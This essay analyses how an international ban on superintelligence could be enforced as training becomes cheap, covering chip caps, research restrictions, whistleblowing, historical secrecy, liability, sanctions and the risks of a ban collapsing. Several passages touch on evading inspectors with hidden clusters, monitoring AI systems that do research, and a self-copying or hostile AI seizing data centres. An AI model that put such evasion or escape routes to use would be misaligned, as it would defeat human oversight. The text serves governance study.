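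A memory cap would make illegal training harder, but it would also reduce privacy. With 8 GB cards instead of 32 GB cards, a violator would need four times as many to hold the same model during standard training, or about 180 for a model with 90 billion parameters. The cap would also restrict ordinary users, because a 32 GB card can run a model with about 40 billion parameters, while an 8 GB card can run one with perhaps 10 billion. Many people run models at home because they don't want to share their conversations with a company, and a low cap would push them towards remote services.

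Aarne and Petrie mention a cheaper option: selling chips that, like those in games consoles, run only approved programs. This would preserve the chips' speed for games and would not require monitoring. However, owners could no longer write and run whatever software they wanted, and the company or government that approved programs would have a lot of power. A speed cap preserves more of what makes a personal computer useful.

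Inspectors could check that factories respected a speed cap by testing a random sample. Aarne and Petrie give this formula for a related problem, finding chips that someone has secretly altered:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share tested)^(number of faulty chips)

If a factory hid 1,000 overly fast cards among the rest and inspectors tested one card in a thousand, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. With 40 million cards produced each year, they would need to test 40,000 a year.

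A cap on new chips would not affect the cards people already own, and Aarne and Petrie consider recalling them impractical. If 200 million cards were in use when the cap began and a tenth of those remaining failed each year, about 70 million would still work after ten years. A cap therefore has to start long before home hardware becomes dangerous, when the danger is hardest to demonstrate to the public. Aarne and Petrie doubt that restricting consumer cards would be worthwhile and think governments could probably exempt them.

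Their view is reasonable while a dangerous run takes dozens of cards and algorithms are improving quickly. But if a ban has slowed algorithmic progress to 1.5-fold a year or less, a freeze on the fastest gaming cards looks worthwhile. It would affect a small part of the consumer market. Nvidia's whole gaming business had revenue of about $11 billion in its 2025 financial year, around 1% of the yearly cost of Bostrom's surveillance system. That figure excludes the value people would lose from better games, films and home research, but the freeze would be easy to reverse and would create no records about anyone.

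Extending the freeze to laptops and phones would be much harder to justify. It would affect more than a billion devices sold each year, and even with the freeze, MIRI's limit would fall below the speed of today's basic laptop after about 16 years at a yearly gain of 1.5 times. Governments would then have to either monitor ordinary computers and accept the resulting false alarms and risks of abuse, or stop relying on hardware limits to enforce the ban.

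## Enforcing a ban once compute limits no longer bind

Once a few home computers can train a dangerous system, a government that won't monitor every home has to control something other than hardware. It could restrict research, control finished models and training data, punish violators, rely on scientists' own norms, or use sanctions and force against other states. Most of these measures depend on finding something large, such as a company or a data centre, so they are much less effective against a few people with cheap equipment.

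### What a research restriction would prohibit

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts four kinds of research: better methods for training general-purpose AI, training methods that work outside monitored facilities, improvements in making AI chips, and designs for faster or more efficient chips. An international office would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Funding, teaching or publishing banned research would also be illegal, so that nobody could escape the rules by splitting a project between countries. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted if it didn't advance general abilities. That boundary would be hard to draw, because a method that halves the compute needed to train a medical model may do the same for a general one.

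The draft also calls for a list of approved techniques. Anyone training a model with more than 10^22 FLOP would have to show inspectors all the code and data, and could use only methods on the list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) explains how inspecting code at large data centres could expose a secret project. Violators could test ideas on a small hidden cluster, but they would want a large data centre for the final training run, where inspectors would see an unfamiliar method in the code. This stops working once the final run is small enough for the hidden cluster.

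### Interviews, auditors and informants

Scher and colleagues estimate from several rough counts that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research. Leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Top AI conferences attract about 70,000 people, and millions more have at least basic technical knowledge. Under the draft, officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics and track their jobs, and auditors would work inside former AI companies.

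The size of the group determines whether this is practical. If each interviewer could do 400 interviews a year, interviewing 30,000 people twice a year would take 150 interviewers, and interviewing 10 million would take 50,000. Barnett adds that researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and that governments may not let inspectors into classified programmes. However, a government would find it hard to recruit top researchers in secret while there are so few of them.

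Scher describes 28 ways to verify or support research restrictions, and expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective against secret projects. Governments could model rewards for whistleblowers on those of the US financial regulator, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. A secret state project would never pay a fine, so the governments enforcing the ban would have to fund the rewards. They could also offer asylum to informants and their families.

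Whistleblowing works best against large teams. If each member has a 2% chance of reporting a project, someone on a team of 70 will probably report it, but the chance that someone on a team of five will is only about 10%.

Inspectors could also demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the treaty's Executive Council would have to agree unanimously, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stronger because a country can't refuse an inspection that another country requests, but Scher notes that no country has ever requested one.

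Supporters expect the law itself to deter most researchers. *Why a research ban?* guesses that a ban on publishing new algorithms would deter 99.9% of people, leaving the police and intelligence agencies to deal with the rest. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If 30,000 people have the skills, the first guess implies 30 violators, and the second implies as much effort as 300 to 3,000 of those people put in now. Even 30 could matter, since eight people wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer.

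### Why research restrictions work best early

As long as a dangerous system needs a lot of computation, a violator has to find both a better method and enough chips. Scher notes that testing ideas at larger scale takes more hardware, which makes the researchers easier to notice. When the final system is itself small, a small experiment is enough to test an idea.

Restrictions that slow algorithmic progress also extend the ban by more if they start early. Suppose they slow progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year. If a dangerous system needs 10,000 times as much computation as a violator can use unnoticed, the restrictions add about 14 years to the ban. If it needs only ten times as much, they add 3.6 years. They add nothing once a violator can build the system unnoticed using methods that are already public.

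Governments can't withdraw those methods, because thousands of people have copies of the papers and code, and many remember the ideas. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that AI research is so open, and researchers change jobs so often, that breakthroughs rarely stay within one institution or country. AI companies could still protect what they haven't published. Scher expects this to delay secret projects at first, but warns that algorithmic secrets are hard to protect because they are often small pieces of knowledge.

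### Secrecy in nuclear physics

Physicists tried twice to keep research on nuclear fission secret. In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, feared that fission could sustain a chain reaction and make a bomb possible. He had secretly patented the idea of a chain reaction in 1934, but according to MIRI's *New report* (2015), the patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. This time he and several colleagues asked laboratories outside the dictatorships to delay publication. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the bomb project, leading American and British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot in Paris refused.

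According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Joliot's team had seen a news report wrongly suggesting that Americans had already published their result. The team also feared losing funding for nuclear power research if rivals published first. This one laboratory's refusal was enough to defeat the plan. Its next paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and both countries began official research.

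The second attempt succeeded in June 1940, as German troops were overrunning France. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists, which decided what to withhold. Szilard had already persuaded colleagues to hold back important results. One showed that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for reactors. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon was unsuitable and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained enough of. Another withheld paper described how a reactor could make the element now known as plutonium. But physicists at Berkeley had published the first step of that process before the committee was fully working, because they hadn't realised it was related to fission.

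The withheld papers came out in 1946 (APS News, 2024), so the secrecy lasted about six years. It began under unusually favourable conditions. Few laboratories could do the experiments, the editor of one journal saw nearly all the important American papers, and scientists feared a German victory. AI has far more researchers, and they can post their results online without an editor.

A physical obstacle also reinforced nuclear secrecy. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* quotes physicists who wrote a book about the bomb in 1946 and said that any physicist could work out the book's contents from Smyth's account and other published research. But building a bomb also required uranium or plutonium, which took enormous factories to produce. If AI training becomes cheap, people who know the method will face no similar obstacle.

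### Secrecy in cryptography

Research on encryption needs little equipment, so it is a closer comparison for cheap AI training. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the principles behind modern encryption. According to Corrigan-Gibbs's *Keeping Secrets*, this infuriated the National Security Agency (NSA), which feared losing its ability to read foreign messages.

The NSA sought the kind of control over cryptography research that the US government has over nuclear weapons information, which is secret by default, whoever produces it. Diffie and Landau, in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* (2002), call this effort "a dramatic failure". The NSA had hoped that a committee would recommend legal limits on research, but the committee proposed only that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency for its opinion. The government also issued secrecy orders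 for two inventions, including an inexpensive voice scrambler, but lifted them in 1978 after protests, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982).

Keeping the discovery inside a government hadn't worked for long either. In the early 1970s, researchers at the British intelligence agency GCHQ worked out the same kind of encryption, which they called "non-secret encryption" according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. They kept it classified, but Diffie and Hellman discovered it independently within a few years.

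Controls on products were much more successful. Diffie and Landau judge that export rules prevented the widespread use of strong encryption for about forty years. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad and didn't want to build two versions of each product, so the rules weakened encryption at home too. In the 1990s the internet increased demand for encryption, and open-source software let foreign programmers add it themselves. The government relaxed the rules in 2000.

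A ban on superintelligence might similarly keep prohibited methods out of commercial products long after it stopped being able to control research. That would help only if companies alone could build a dangerous system. However, the ban might have much more public support than controls on encryption did, since many people wanted encryption for their own protection.

### Objections from science and free speech

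Critics of secrecy argue that scientists need open criticism to find mistakes. Some also object that governments have no right to restrict publication. EFF, a digital rights group that fought the encryption rules, opposes export controls on language models. It argues that code is speech, and that depriving the public of the best AI threatens people's rights without making them safer.

American law only partly settles whether the government can restrict the publication of sensitive technical information. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein won two court rulings that export controls on encryption code violated free speech, but the appeals court withdrew its opinion, and the case ended after the government changed the rules. In 1979, the government dropped its case against a magazine that planned to publish the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, so the Supreme Court never decided whether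 the Constitution allows the government to treat nuclear information as secret by default.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a paper from a project that MIRI mentored, concludes that free-speech protection for AI algorithms and outputs "does not foreclose regulation". Preventing researchers from publishing papers would be harder, because American courts presume that the government may not block publication in advance. Rules about which experiments companies may run or which research the government funds would probably be easier to defend.

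Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they argue that it is necessary to preserve the hardware limits and hope to keep it narrow enough to do negligible harm outside AI. Scher also warns that governments could misuse the monitoring to suppress political opponents or legitimate research. The case for restricting publication is weakest if governments start late, because they would limit everyone's speech while violators could still use papers already in circulation.

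### When AI systems do the research

Interviews and criminal penalties target people, so Barnett expects them to be far less effective once AI systems can do the research. Scher explains that a secret project needs both human experts and computation until then, but only computation afterwards.

Davidson and Houlden assume that one H100 could run the equivalent of one human expert. If so, 5,000 hidden H100-equivalents, about one in 8,000 of the world's total, could do the work of the technical staff at all the leading AI companies, and interviewing every human researcher would not reveal the project. Current models are not that capable, and the project would need more chips for experiments.

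Scher and colleagues mainly reply that the halt should come before such a system exists, but this reply has become weaker as AI has taken on more of the research. Scher adds that monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Inspectors could use software to read everything an AI writes in a registered data centre, whereas reading a human researcher's private notes in this way would be unacceptable. Such monitoring would deny violators the use of most of the world's computing power, but they could still use any chips that inspectors had failed to find.

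### Controls on models and data

Governments could monitor what people ask AI systems to do, or allow chips to run only approved models. AI companies already use software to detect some prohibited requests, and Scher thinks they could easily extend it to detect requests for AI research. Proving to foreign inspectors that the monitoring covers everything would be much harder. Users might also disguise their requests.

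A list of approved models would avoid the need to read users' conversations, but inspectors would have to know that no model on it could do prohibited research. Nobody can yet establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, and current methods for removing a dangerous skill are unreliable. The closest precedent is software meant to stop people from copying films and music, which has a poor record.

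Inference controls mainly affect companies with registered data centres. Small groups could run a copied model on a few chips, so Scher thinks inspectors would need to monitor virtually all relevant clusters to have high confidence. Inference controls therefore depend on hardware monitoring and can't replace it.

Better security could keep the most capable models from spreading. It would help against criminals and small groups, but Scher doubts that companies could resist a well-resourced state. If a dangerous model could also copy itself to new computers without human help, even extreme measures might fail. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers such measures, including shutting down the global internet and disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses.

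Limits on training data face similar problems. Scher, for example, suggests capping code at 5% of a model's training data to keep the model from becoming good at AI research. Inspectors could enforce this cap at registered data centres once they had a reliable way to prove which data a developer had used, but a violator elsewhere would ignore it. A training run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 180 billion tokens of text, or roughly 0.7 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Governments have a better chance of protecting data that companies keep private, such as the practice tasks they use for reinforcement learning.

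### Criminal and civil liability

Civil liability can make a company pay for harm only up to the value of what it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company's expected payment is at most $10 billion. Compulsory insurance could raise the limit, but no insurer could cover a global catastrophe, and nobody could sue after human extinction. A small group with few assets has even less to lose. Barnett notes that systems based mainly on liability give governments considerably less assurance than monitoring does.

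Individuals could also face criminal penalties. Scher expects these to include prison, and suggests that several employees from different parts of each high-risk organisation regularly certify that it is doing no prohibited research. American law already requires chief executives to personally certify their companies' financial reports, with criminal penalties for false statements. Certifying research would be cheap and might stop a company from drifting into violations, but Scher expects it to be ineffective against a highly competent violator.

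Deterrence also depends on the chance of being caught. A ten-year sentence with a 5% chance of detection works out to an average of six months in prison. Someone who expects superintelligence to bring enormous wealth, or to cure all diseases, might accept that risk.

### Professional norms

Biologists have shown that scientists can restrain themselves. In 1974 leading researchers called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. At the Asilomar conference the next year, they replaced the pause with safety guidelines. The guidelines still prohibited especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms.

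The pause lasted less than a year, and scientists soon relaxed the guidelines as they became more confident that most of the work was safe. The pause is therefore weak evidence that a norm could hold for decades. Norms also fail to stop determined individuals. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, despite wide agreement among scientists that such work was premature.

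*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites Asilomar as a precedent but argues that legal restrictions will probably be needed unless attitudes among AI researchers change dramatically. It notes that AI companies have strong financial reasons to continue and that many researchers admire advances in AI capabilities.

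Governments could weaken the financial incentive by paying researchers to do other work. In 1994 several governments set up a centre that helped keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. Paying 5,000 AI researchers $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion, about 0.5% of the cost of compensating the owners of all existing AI chips. The best-paid researchers earn far more, and some want to build superintelligence for reasons other than money, but the payments would still leave fewer experts for a secret project to recruit.

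### Sanctions and force against states

If a state tried to build superintelligence, the MIRI draft would have other countries begin with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize chips or bomb data centres. A country that used force would have to announce its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

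Scher and colleagues cite the campaign against Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent. The Stuxnet computer virus, reportedly a joint American and Israeli operation, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. The UN also imposed sanctions, and Iran accepted limits on its programme in 2015. This pressure delayed Iran but left it able to continue, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States still considered the programme dangerous enough to bomb.

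Iraq shows the danger of enforcing a weapons ban on poor evidence. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors oversaw the destruction of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, and the United States and Britain bombed the country in 1998 for obstructing inspections. In 2003 they invaded, partly because of intelligence about weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. A secret AI project on a few servers would leave far less evidence than a weapons factory, so governments would be more likely to miss a real project or attack an imaginary one.

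Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. A threat to bomb data centres in the United States, China or Russia would be much less credible, because each could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Barnett acknowledges that leaders might be unwilling to use force, but expects that those worried enough to stop their own AI development would use it.

When projects are small and hard to find, a government's own fear of superintelligence may deter it better than the threat of being caught. Leaders who believed that superintelligence would kill them and their families would have no reason to build it, even if nobody could catch them. For this to work, every government capable of building it would have to hold that belief for as long as the ban lasts.

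### What each measure can do

Some of the measures slow the erosion of compute limits, some could partly replace the limits, and the rest deter only large organisations.

| Measure | Role | Whom it reaches | Effect once training is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research restrictions and the list of approved techniques | Slows erosion | Companies, universities and cooperative states | Prevents further advances but can't undo earlier ones |
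| Professional norms and paid alternatives | Slows erosion | Most researchers | Leaves fewer people willing to help a violator |
| Security for models, data and unpublished methods | Slows erosion | Companies, and the small groups that might steal from them | Protects only what hasn't already spread |
| Criminal penalties | Slows erosion | Companies and individuals | Depends on finding the violator |
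| Intelligence agencies, interviews and whistleblowers | Partly replaces compute limits | Companies, state projects and sizeable teams | Works while projects need many people |
| Inference controls | Partly replaces the training cap | Companies with registered data centres | Misses hidden chips and home computers |
| Civil liability | Deters large organisations | Companies with substantial assets | Little effect on small groups |
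| Sanctions and force | Deters large organisations | States, and companies through their governments | Needs a visible target |

Intelligence work is the closest substitute for compute limits, because the people involved in a project can reveal it however little hardware it uses. Automated research would remove much of that advantage, because a project would need far fewer people. If training also took little compute, none of the measures in this section could reliably stop a small group that already had the necessary models and methods.

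## Deciding how long to rely on a ban

A compute-based ban can therefore only delay superintelligence. Supporters of restraint disagree about how long the delay needs to be and what people should do during it.

### How long the main proposals would hold

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban, but they don't expect it to be permanent. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, part of the book's online supplement, argues that governments probably can't stop AI research completely and that, with enough time, researchers will find much cheaper ways to build AI or somebody will get around the ban. Even studying existing models to understand them could speed this up. Yudkowsky and Soares expect researchers to learn enough to build far more efficient AI long before they learn enough to make it safe. They also think a permanent ban would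 be wrong, because they want humanity's descendants to be free to explore the stars and become whatever they wish.

Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time during a ban to develop biotechnology that makes people much more intelligent. Scientists usually learn by trial and error, but Yudkowsky and Soares believe humanity has to get superintelligence right on the first attempt. They hope for researchers clever enough never to predict that a project will finish on time and within budget unless it will.

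Waiting for genetically enhanced researchers could take longer than a ban can last. In the AI Futures Project's online discussion of Plan A, someone who had co-written an earlier proposal to edit adults' genes called that proposal "very overly optimistic". The same person thought that heritable genetic changes made before birth would quite likely work within a couple of decades. If the first such children are born in 20 years and begin research at 25, the ban has to hold for 45 years. A ban with a margin of two to four orders of magnitude would last that long only if algorithms improved by no more than a factor of about 1.1 to 1.2 a year. A member of the project also doubted that cleverer people would be more cautious, since many of those now racing to build superintelligence are already very intelligent.

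Scher and colleagues at MIRI would end their proposed agreement when certain conditions are met instead of on a fixed date. Possible conditions include a research field with years of success at making AI safe, wide agreement that its methods would work for superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. A single, globally monitored project would then continue development. The researchers want an agreement that can last for decades because nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, and leaders can always end a long halt early. They don't want to rely on AI to solve the problem during a short pause, since early systems may be too weak to solve it and stronger ones too dangerous to trust.

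The AI Futures Project's Plan A is a managed slowdown. Axios reports that the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. The plan would pause AI development in the mid-2030s, when systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and have huge numbers of them work on safety inside guarded data centres.

In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander explains why the project wants to finish within a decade or two. Treaties decay, a violator with hidden chips has time to catch up, and better technology eventually makes verification impossible. A long delay also leaves people exposed to dangers that AI might help prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Alexander concludes that the right delay is "decades and not centuries". Among past treaties, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, but the START treaties limited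 American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades.

In Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) distinguishes powerful AI that governments should manage from developments they should prohibit, above all a runaway to superintelligence. He argues that superintelligence would take power from its builders rather than give it to them. Unlike Plan A's slowdown, this prohibition has no target date for building superintelligence.

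Aguirre hopes that controls inside chips can make a ban enforceable. A chip could be built to connect only to chips on an approved list, or to stop after a licensed number of FLOP until its owner got permission to continue. Most modern phones already contain security hardware of this general kind. These controls could make a ban last longer, but they wouldn't limit older computers that lack them.

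### Whether a permanent ban must tighten or fail

These proposals all have to deal with the same argument, that a permanent compute-based ban must either get stricter without end or eventually fail. It has three premises:

- Better algorithms keep reducing the computation that a dangerous system needs.
- No minimum requirement stops that fall before it reaches consumer hardware.
- Other measures are too weak to enforce the ban by themselves.

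There is good evidence that algorithms will keep improving for the next ten or twenty years. Every estimate of the rate shows some improvement, even at a fixed amount of computation, and governments can't make people forget published methods. Whether improvement would continue for a century under a ban is less certain. The AI Futures Project describes a Plan S, a nearly complete halt in which AI research becomes as taboo as human cloning and progress is at least ten times slower. If algorithms took ten years to make the threefold gain they usually make in one, they would improve by about 12% a year, and a 10,000-fold margin would last 84 years instead of 8.

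*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, doubts that a taboo could achieve this. The reviewer expects a tenfold slowdown to require massive, intrusive surveillance, because the boundary between legitimate and forbidden research is much less clear for AI than for cloning.

The premise about a minimum has the weakest support. Some minimum must exist, but it would help a ban only if it were above what ordinary computers can do. If the minimum were 10^24 FLOP, the middle estimate for the computation a human brain does in its first 30 years, a violator would need about 77 of today's top gaming cards for two years. Governments could then keep the cluster limit near its present level, provided they also kept consumer cards from getting faster. If the minimum were 10^22 FLOP, the low end of the range for the brain, one card would be enough. AI might also learn more efficiently than people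 do, in which case the estimates for the brain would not set a minimum.

Other measures can be strong until a few people have cheap hardware and AI that can do research for them, but they are clearly too weak after that. For example, nobody has credibly shown that they cloned a human being, although scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and fertility clinics have much of the necessary equipment. But people would gain little from cloning a child, while they might expect enormous wealth or power from building superintelligence.

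The argument is therefore a strong reason not to rely on compute limits permanently, but a weak reason to reject a twenty-year ban. A long ban could also fail through bad luck or politics while its limits were still adequate, so a ban with no planned way to end it relies on avoiding both kinds of failure indefinitely. If the chance of failure through bad luck or politics were 1% a year, it would be 18% over 20 years and 63% over a century.

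### What happens if a long ban collapses

The longer a ban lasts, the more dangerous its collapse could be, because more chips and methods will have piled up unused, a buildup known as overhang. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a training cap leads to rapid progress later only if developers can catch up to where they would have been without the cap once it suddenly ends or someone evades it.

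If a ban ended, developers probably couldn't catch up completely to where they would have been without it. They learn from each training run, so a run of 10^28 FLOP goes better for a company that did one of 10^27 FLOP the year before. A ban would also interrupt the revenue and investment that AI progress brings. However, part of the jump in training compute could happen almost at once, because the largest existing data centre could perform 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's cap, in about eight days.

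Forethought thinks Plan A would make this problem much worse, and compares the unused chips to dry tinder. The plan would pause software progress while the stock of chips kept growing. If the deal then broke down, the extra chips could speed up an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes such an explosion about five times as fast:

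speed-up = 5^(log10 of the growth in compute)

The table applies this rule to an explosion that would have taken a year with 2030 chips. The last two rows extend the rule to a ban that freezes the chip supply.

| Compute when the deal collapses, relative to 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 times (Plan A in 2040) | 625 times as fast | 14 hours |
| 100 times (Plan A in 2033) | 25 times | 15 days |
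| The same (total chip stock frozen) | No change | 1 year |
| 35% (no new chips, and a tenth fail each year for ten years) | About half | 2 years |

The shortest estimates of how long an intelligence explosion would take are hard to believe, because some experiments take days however many chips are available, and researchers need those results before they can choose the next experiment. But even an explosion lasting a few months would leave governments little time to respond.

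The list of banned algorithms would also grow. Plan A requires companies to publish their algorithms, and participating countries then decide which are too dangerous to use. A violator could adopt all the banned ones at once. Over time, more companies and countries would have enough chips to start an intelligence explosion, so each might be tempted to break the deal before another did.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without the deal. Forethought points out that if an intelligence explosion already had a 99% chance of killing everyone, speeding it up could hardly make things worse. But if compute shortages would otherwise have prevented an explosion and the risk of extinction was 10%, Plan A's extra chips could greatly increase the danger.

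*Plan A by AI 2040* replies that when the intelligence explosion starts, its speed may matter less to the risk than how much people know by then about making AI safe. That knowledge should grow during the slowdown. People and AI systems would also have some influence over how fast the explosion went. This reply is reasonable if safety research succeeds, but a deal could collapse before it does.

The main safeguard in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed deal, is that the United States and China could destroy each other's data centres. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the deal for having no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. A Plan A author replied that even a loosely structured deal would be a significant improvement on the present situation, and invited better proposals. The critic then added that the threat has no clear trigger. Radar can show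 that a country has launched nuclear missiles, but the warning of a dangerous AI project might come from a panel of experts who disagree.

The plan adds chips so that developers can make AI more capable by using larger models that reason in readable text, instead of more efficient models whose reasoning people can't follow. Forethought agrees that this is a big safety advantage but leans towards freezing hardware first and letting software advance slowly. If that proved unsafe, governments could add chips later, whereas it would be very hard to persuade countries to destroy valuable existing chips. Two big drawbacks of this approach are that it gives up the safety advantage of larger models and that new algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do.

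A ban on superintelligence has less need for extra chips, because it doesn't aim to make AI more capable. But the MIRI draft would let chip factories keep operating. If the world's stock of chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would be about 14,000 times as large after ten years, a bigger increase than under Plan A. Demand would probably fall too far for that to happen, but a treaty could rule it out by capping the total stock.

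Freezing chips would not stop algorithms from improving. If algorithms became 1.5 times as efficient each year, they would be 58 times as efficient after ten years. If this sped up an intelligence explosion as much as having 58 times as many chips would, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about three weeks. With a yearly gain of 1.1 times, it would take six months. Without both a chip freeze and strong research restrictions, the collapse of a long ban would therefore be more dangerous than the situation when the ban began.

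Dismantling the chip supply chain would leave more time to recover if the deal collapsed. A commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion estimates that countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild it and train advanced AI again, and could revive the deal in the meantime. The project worried that hidden chips would then matter more, but the commenter replied that a secret AI project would also have less to take over. Under Plan A, a hostile AI could seize huge data centres and a large robot workforce. If these didn't exist, it would have to build its own, which spies would probably notice.

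### Keeping a lead for defence

Leading developers could use their head start to build defences before dangerous capabilities spread. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why they usually have a head start. As training becomes more efficient, more people can afford a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But the same gains let the biggest spenders reach higher levels of performance, so they tend to discover new capabilities first.

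The length of the head start is roughly:

lead time = ln(leader's training compute ÷ follower's training compute) ÷ ln(yearly catch-up factor)

If the leader uses 10^27 FLOP and the follower 10^24, and the computation needed to match an existing model falls by a factor of 10 to 20 each year, the leader is 2.3 to 3 years ahead. It could use that time, for example, to find and fix software flaws before weaker models could exploit them.

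Pilz and colleagues add that leaders lose much of this advantage when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so smaller developers have been able to catch up. A ban creates a similar ceiling by law. If lawful developers may use only 10^24 FLOP, they have no compute advantage over a violator who uses the same amount. If regulators keep lowering the cap to hold capabilities steady, a violator can build more capable AI than anyone else, and defenders may learn about a new capability only when someone attacks them with it.

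Defenders would keep their lead in existing capabilities for a while, because the MIRI draft lets people keep running models trained above the cap. If research restrictions reduced the catch-up factor to 1.5 a year, a follower with 10^24 FLOP would need 17 years to match a model trained with 10^27. Leaked weights would end that protection immediately, so governments should start building defences as soon as the ban begins.

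A lead also helps less where attackers have the advantage. Pilz and colleagues warn that better models might not be enough to defend against biological weapons. Scher and colleagues point out that attackers may be able to do great damage for a period even where defence eventually wins. With superintelligence, the leader's own system could be the threat, and building it first would then give no protection. Pilz and colleagues advise governments to act early against capabilities that strongly favour attackers or that nobody can control. The case for defence is therefore a good reason to allow specialised defensive AI during a ban, but not to let a leading company build superintelligence.

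### Signs that a ban is running out

Governments will need to know whether a ban is weakening faster than they planned. Three signs are especially useful:

| Sign | Worrying result | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Capability at the cap | Lawful models get much better at AI research, or need far less computation for the same score | Lower the cap and the cluster limit, and approve fewer training methods |
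| Size of covert runs | Inspectors find a larger run than the ban was designed to withstand | Trace missing chips and move more small clusters into inspected buildings |
| Consumer hardware | The cluster limit is within about ten years of falling below a top gaming card's speed | Freeze the speed of new cards and prepare to end the ban |

Inspectors could measure capability at the cap by testing the best lawful models and recording how much computation approved methods need to reach a fixed score. If that amount fell threefold each year instead of 1.5-fold, the time left would be 63% shorter. These tests would miss methods that violators kept secret, so governments should assume that violators can do more with the same computation than the tests show.

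Lowering the cap doesn't stop covert runs, because the people running them already ignore it. If inspectors find a run of 10^25 FLOP when planners had allowed for 10^24, the ban loses 5.7 years at a yearly gain of 1.5 times. Finding no covert runs may only mean that inspectors are searching badly. Governments could test the inspectors by hiding clusters for them to find. If inspectors found 15 out of 20, they would probably be missing at least a quarter of the real ones.

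For consumer hardware, it would help to keep recalculating what share of the world's phones and computers would be needed to train a frontier model. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts it at 5–10%. If the share fell to 0.1%, that would be about 6.5 million devices, and criminals have already secretly taken over networks of millions of computers.

Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing unregulated and periodically reviewing which technologies to control. Once a review shows that home computers are dangerous, governments can no longer both keep the ban and leave small-scale computing unregulated. They would have to monitor homes or replace the ban, perhaps with the globally monitored project that Scher and colleagues describe. AI Impacts suggests raising a training ceiling gradually instead of letting it expire, which would also reduce the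 sudden jump from overhang.

Leaders would need to prepare this exit while the limits still worked. If a monitored project takes five years to set up, they should start when the ban is projected to last about eleven more years. The additional time allows for a tenfold error in the estimated compute requirement, which would change the ban's lifetime by 5.7 years at a yearly gain of 1.5 times.
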